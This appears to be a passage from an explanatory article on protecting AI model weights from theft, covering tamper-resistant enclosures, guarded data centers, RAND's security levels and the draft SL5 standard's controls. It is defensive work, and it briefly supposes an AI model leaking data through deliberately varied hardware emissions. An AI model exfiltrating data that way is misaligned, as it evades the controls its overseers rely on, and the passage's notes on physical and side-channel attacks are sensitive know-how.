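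Buyers also have no suitable standard for comparing products. Petrie and colleagues note that no existing standard covers tamper protection for AI chips. Longview Philanthropy considers FIPS 140-3 a good starting point but expects AI accelerators to require new research.

Another disagreement is whether the enclosure's design can be public. FlexHEG depends on openness, because governments won't trust a device they can't inspect. But makers of tamper-responding hardware usually keep their designs secret, since attackers have a greater advantage against physical defenses than against good encryption. One question in the forum post is whether someone with the full plans could easily get around the protection. If so, giving outsiders the plans to check would weaken the enclosure, and the maker would have to protect the plans from states. Only tests by skilled attackers who have the plans can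 settle this for a particular product.

### Guards, cameras and inspections

Petrie and Aarne note that the largest possible "secure enclosure" is an entire data center. A developer with its own building could leave the accelerators unsealed or lightly sealed and rely on guards, locked doors and cameras. The SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues combines secure construction and controlled entrances with shielded racks.

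According to the forum post, the advantage of this approach is that a seal in a guarded building only has to delay an attacker until somebody notices. Technicians can open the machines for repairs, and a flaw in the seal doesn't immediately lead to disaster. Designers can therefore use simpler technology and fix problems as they find them. Spot inspections can show whether someone has opened a box, and several parties who don't trust one another could monitor the same building.

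This approach depends on people noticing a break-in and acting on it. Cameras can be hacked, and a guard may not recognize an interposer that a technician attaches during routine maintenance. The argument also works better for controlling chips than for protecting weights. The post assumes that a thief would need months to make good use of stolen GPUs, giving the authorities time to respond, but someone who copies weights while inside the building can use them as soon as they have enough computing power.

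Longview Philanthropy says that seals and inspections best deter attackers who fear being caught, while a rival state that doesn't care about being caught can probably defeat any enclosure. A foreign intelligence service stealing weights may be closer to the second case, since it keeps the weights even if the developer discovers the theft.

Another way to use the building as the boundary is to monitor its cables. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes taps on every data cable between an AI cluster and the outside world. The taps record hashes of all traffic, and an auditor can later demand the original data and check it against the hashes. A gateway also removes hidden signals, such as those in the timing of messages. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers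 for a few months.

Their system is meant for verifying agreements, but it would also make it hard to send weights out through the tapped cables without leaving a record. It wouldn't stop an insider from carrying out a storage device or a written copy of the weight key. The auditor might discover a theft only after the weights were gone, so a developer would need to combine the taps with a strict limit on how much data can leave. Longview Philanthropy lists secure limits of this kind among the projects it wants to fund.

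Guards can interrupt an outsider who needs hours with a server, while a tamper-responding enclosure can react to an authorized technician who needs only minutes. The secrets in the chips add a third obstacle, because a stolen machine must still authenticate to the key service. A developer that controls its own building can combine all three and tolerate weaknesses in each. On a customer's premises, the developer has no guards of its own, and the customer's guards work for the party that might steal the weights, so the enclosure and the chips have to stop the theft by themselves.

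## The SL5 standard: hardware requirements against state-backed theft

In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels for AI systems, SL1 to SL5, each with a list of recommended measures. The levels differ in the attackers that a system should withstand:

| Level | Attacker | Example of a hardware measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Ordinary devices with a root of trust |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Encrypted disks |
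| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Dedicated machines for weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can run more than 100 a year | Confidential computing |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Formal verification of key hardware |

An SL5 attacker is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of public knowledge. RAND defines each of the first four levels as "likely" to stop the attackers it is designed for, but claims only that an SL5 system could plausibly stop most attacks of this kind.

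### Which theft routes hardware addresses

RAND sorts its 38 routes to weight theft into nine categories. It doesn't specify which ones a root of trust or a tamper-responding enclosure would help against, but a generous count gives 11:

| Category | Routes | Routes that such hardware obstructs |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | 1: attacks on outdated software, if version checks block it |
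| Compromising credentials | 4 | 0 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | 1: theft of secret keys |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 0 |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | 0 |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | 2: side channels and wiretaps |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | 6: all except getting past locks and guards |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | 1: altered equipment |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 0 |

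The hardware makes only some of these 11 routes harder. For example, an enclosure can erase its keys when armed intruders break it open, but it can't help if they force an employee to approve a transfer. Confidential computing would make more of the routes harder, because it also works against remote intruders. The remaining routes include bribery, password theft and finding a less secure copy of the weights. RAND warns that extra protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for a gap in another.

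The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on how feasible ordinary digital attacks are, but their estimates varied widely for attacks through physical access, side channels and supply chains. Developers therefore have the least reliable estimates for many of the threats that special hardware addresses.

### The draft standard and its control numbers

RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible. Its technical group of about 100 people includes government security specialists, data-center operators and engineers from AI companies.

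Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the standard in March 2026. It covers only measures that organizations must plan years ahead. It adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalog of security controls, and keeps the catalog's numbering. The web version, updated on June 4, 2026, has 43 controls. The machine-security part of the SL5 Task Force's *Security Architecture Overview* has not changed since March.

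The standard puts every computer with direct access to the most sensitive weights in a *Weight Enclave*, an isolated network within a single building. These are the main requirements for AI accelerators there:

| Control | Requirement | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| IA-3 | Prove identity and configuration to remote parties; authenticate other accelerators without relying on the host | – |
| SC-28(3) | Keep keys in a dedicated secure element that the host can't access | – |
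| SI-7(9) | Verify the boot process and store measurements for attestation | – |
| SI-7(10) | Reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature | – |
| SC-49 | Block the host from sensitive memory, under the accelerator's own control | – |
| SC-8(1) | Encrypt all data on links between chips | – |
| SR-9 | Protect every place where confidential data is unencrypted against tampering | Which mechanisms to use |
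| SR-9(1) | Protect the chip against tampering during design, manufacture and integration | – |
| SI-7(15) | Run only signed code, and prevent approved operations from combining to leak data | Whether the proposed methods work for real workloads |

The standard is voluntary. A company's own security chief can certify its buildings, and the draft lists the value of this self-certification as an open question.

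A root-of-trust block like Caliptra could provide much of what the first four controls require. The other controls need changes elsewhere in the accelerator or its enclosure.

The draft's SI-7(10) requires only the manufacturer's signature on firmware, which makes it weaker in this respect than Caliptra's rule, which requires signatures from both the chip vendor and the owner. A state that stole the manufacturer's signing key could therefore get malicious firmware past the draft's signature check. The key service would still have to reject the firmware's unfamiliar hash.

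None of these controls requires an open-source root of trust. But RAND's SL4 measures include an audit of the source code for all hardware used on devices, and its SL5 measures add formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. Outsiders can attempt both the audit and the verification on OpenTitan or Caliptra because they are open source.

**Memory isolation and encrypted links.** The draft requires encryption between accelerators and also on the whole path from the data's source to the accelerator. The accelerator must carry out the steps in this order:

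1. It receives encrypted weights through the host.
2. It blocks the host from the memory where it will decrypt them.
3. It decrypts the weights and runs the model.
4. It encrypts any results that will leave through the host.
5. It gives the host access to the encrypted results.

If the accelerator decrypted the weights before blocking access, a compromised host could copy them in between. SC-49 also prohibits the host from overriding the block, even with full administrator privileges.

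The draft extends tamper protection beyond the root of trust to the compute cores and accelerator memory, because weights are unencrypted there. However, SR-9 says only that the response to tampering "may include" erasing sensitive data. It also doesn't require a FIPS 140-3 level for the accelerator or its enclosure, although the draft requires Level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between buildings. An enclosure that only raised an alarm when it detected an intrusion could perhaps meet SR-9 as written, but the thief might copy the weights before anyone arrived.

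**Signed code.** SI-7(15) covers firmware and the small programs that perform each calculation. Since a compromised host could run approved programs in a harmful order, the draft suggests two defenses. Firmware could enforce an approved sequence, as in the Ascend-CC research design. Or developers could combine many operations into one program, called a fused kernel, and verify that it doesn't leak data. The second method wouldn't need the chip maker's help, but it could make the software more complicated. The draft leaves open whether either method is practical for training, inference, fine-tuning and research into how models work internally.

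SI-7(15) also requires continuous attestation, with logs that reveal tampering. In most current systems, a machine proves what software it has loaded only at startup.

### Why the work has to start before the chips exist

Thiergart and colleagues find that current commercial accelerators fall short. They cite Blackwell's dependence on the CPU, the exclusion of physical attacks, and the lack of a defense against harmful combinations of approved operations.

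The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. A company could sign more of its code or retrain its guards in six months, but it can't add memory isolation to a finished chip. Under control SA-4, buyers should therefore put the hardware features in their purchase contracts and approach chip makers while the architecture is still under discussion.

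Petrie and Aarne estimate that such design changes take one to four years, so changes that chip makers accepted at the end of 2026 would arrive between late 2027 and late 2030. The draft lists the availability of suitable accelerators as an open question, so its target date is far from certain.

SR-5(2) requires buyers to test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. They check that the host can't read protected memory, that attestation works, and that the chip rejects unsigned code. These tests would catch a missing or faulty feature, but probably not a dormant hardware Trojan.

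### Shielded buildings and vetted staff

Even if an accelerator met every requirement, a state could bribe an authorized user or find a flaw in the chip. The draft therefore calls for other barriers around the hardware.

SL5 computers have no connection to outside networks. They are kept in "Red Zones", which follow US rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, and entrances have two interlocking doors (PE-3(8)). The standard forbids wireless devices, cameras and microphones (SC-15(3)).

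Radio shielding and power conditioning keep outsiders from measuring emissions or power use (PE-19(1)). SA-4 also requires racks that process the protected models in Weight Enclaves to have their own shielding, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The draft leaves open whether a lower figure would be enough. The rack shielding also makes it harder for an AI model to send out data by deliberately varying the hardware's emissions.

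Physical attacks are a threat even in such a building. The intelligence rules call for guards to respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the room's contents are stored. Once a thief has prepared the server, the three-minute TEE.fail attack could finish before the guards arrive, unless the enclosure or the chip stops it.

Insiders can steal weights without setting off an alarm. The draft requires two people with the highest clearance to be present in a Red Zone at all times (PE-2(3)), and two people to authorize sensitive operations on weights or their keys (AC-3(2)). Staff complete a private version of the US government's security questionnaire, and the company rescreens those with the most access every 13 months (PS-3). But companies can't use all the records available to a government, and the draft leaves open whether private vetting can be good enough.

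### One terabyte at one megabit per second

Control SC-7(10) requires hardware that limits how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave. The limit still applies when an intruder controls the software inside and nobody has noticed. Take a one-terabyte model and an assumed limit of one megabit per second:

```
1 terabyte                          = 8 × 10^12 bits
8 × 10^12 bits / 10^6 bits per second = 8 × 10^6 seconds
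                                    = about 93 days
```

The table compares this with other limits. It assumes that a token takes up four bytes of text.

| Limit per second | Time to copy one terabyte | Tokens that can leave per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 2.2 hours | 31 million |
| 10 megabits | 9 days | 310,000 |
| 1 megabit | 93 days | 31,000 |
| 100 kilobits | 2.5 years | 3,100 |

Copying would take longer if the thief had to share the connection with legitimate traffic. But a thief who could run code in the enclave might first shorten each weight from eight bits to four, which would cut the time to about 46 days with some loss of quality.

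An SL5 attacker may spend years on an operation, so 93 days is too short if nobody notices the copying. The developer would need a stricter limit, reliable monitoring, or a model that becomes obsolete quickly. The draft doesn't set a number and lists the right threshold as an open question. Some of RAND's experts considered such limits very useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work.

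The draft suggests ways to use less bandwidth, such as removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers and doing more of the analysis inside the enclave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted storage devices that people carry between buildings. This could make training one model across several sites impractical, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training.

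A bandwidth limit does not protect the key, because a 256-bit key can be sent in about a quarter of a millisecond at one megabit per second. SC-28(3), the control on key storage, addresses that risk. The limit still slows a thief who can read the decrypted weights and so doesn't need the key.

### What AI companies claim and promise

According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page by IST, the think tank that has hosted the project, current best practices at leading AI companies don't reach SL5. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart estimated informally that most of these companies were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that a few might have begun on SL4. Some researchers still kept weights on their own computers, where data center protections wouldn't help. A 2026 newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the companies at roughly SL3. It also mentions a reported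 breach in April 2026 in which unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access, but it doesn't describe any theft of the model's weights.

In their public policies, the companies have committed to less than SL5. Nevo, who led RAND's study, writes in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that in 2025 Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Nevo also found that OpenAI's policy at the time included no concrete security commitments for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

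Anthropic explains that its original 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, including against weight theft, if a model passed certain capability thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, version 3.0, from February 2026, made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry and dropped Anthropic's commitment to pause development if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Anthropic argued that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them. It did not lower its existing protections. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 still has a separate chapter of recommendations for the industry.

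Anthropic also worked with Pattern Labs to publish the confidential-inference design that puts weights in TEEs, the kind of protection RAND asks for at SL4. But outsiders can't determine from a published design which of a company's models have that protection today.

### Would companies accept SL5, and would it work?

Critics argue that no AI company would accept these restrictions. A company that sells access to its best model needs copies of the weights on internet-connected servers, which SL5 rules out. If it keeps one copy in an SL5 building and another on ordinary servers, a thief will go after the second.

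Thiergart acknowledges much of this. In the 2025 talk, she said that US security clearances take too long for the industry, that strict secrecy between teams would make work prohibitively slow, and that few engineers would move to a remote data center. She also listed as unsolved whether a company could still run its models for users at all under SL5.

The draft avoids part of the problem by focusing on a company that is close to automating its AI research. According to the draft, such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling it. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their strongest publicly available models, so SL5 would fit only the models they keep for internal use.

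Other skeptics think SL5 would fail even if a company adopted it in full. US intelligence agencies have lost secrets despite strict security, and some of RAND's experts claimed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Other experts, by contrast, thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every kind of attacker.

Supporters reply that they want to make SL5 an option, not impose it on everyone now. Nevo argues that developing the tools doesn't slow AI progress, because companies or the government can decide later whether to use them. Nevo expects companies to invest too little on their own, because they suffer only part of the harm from a theft and may fall behind competitors if they spend heavily on security. The US government could pay for research on secure components, share anti-tamper technology that it has kept to itself, and build secure data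 centers for tens of billions of dollars.

This is a good answer to the complaint about cost, and Anthropic's change of policy supports the claim that companies won't act alone. But a company that waits to exercise the option risks a state copying the weights during the six months of preparation, and moving the model into an SL5 building afterwards won't get them back.

In response to the claim that SL5 would fail, Thiergart says that defenders can at least make attacks much more expensive. A state that has to combine a bribed employee, a chip flaw and months of undetected copying may choose an easier target or fail at one of the steps. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a complete SL5 system.

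The task force's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centers with leading AI companies, according to MATS, a research training program. These may provide the first practical evidence about the standard by showing whether engineers can work under its restrictions. Nevo proposes that US intelligence agencies attack important AI systems every quarter to test whether the defenses would hold. The agencies would use insider credentials, physical break-ins and software flaws that the defenders don't know about.
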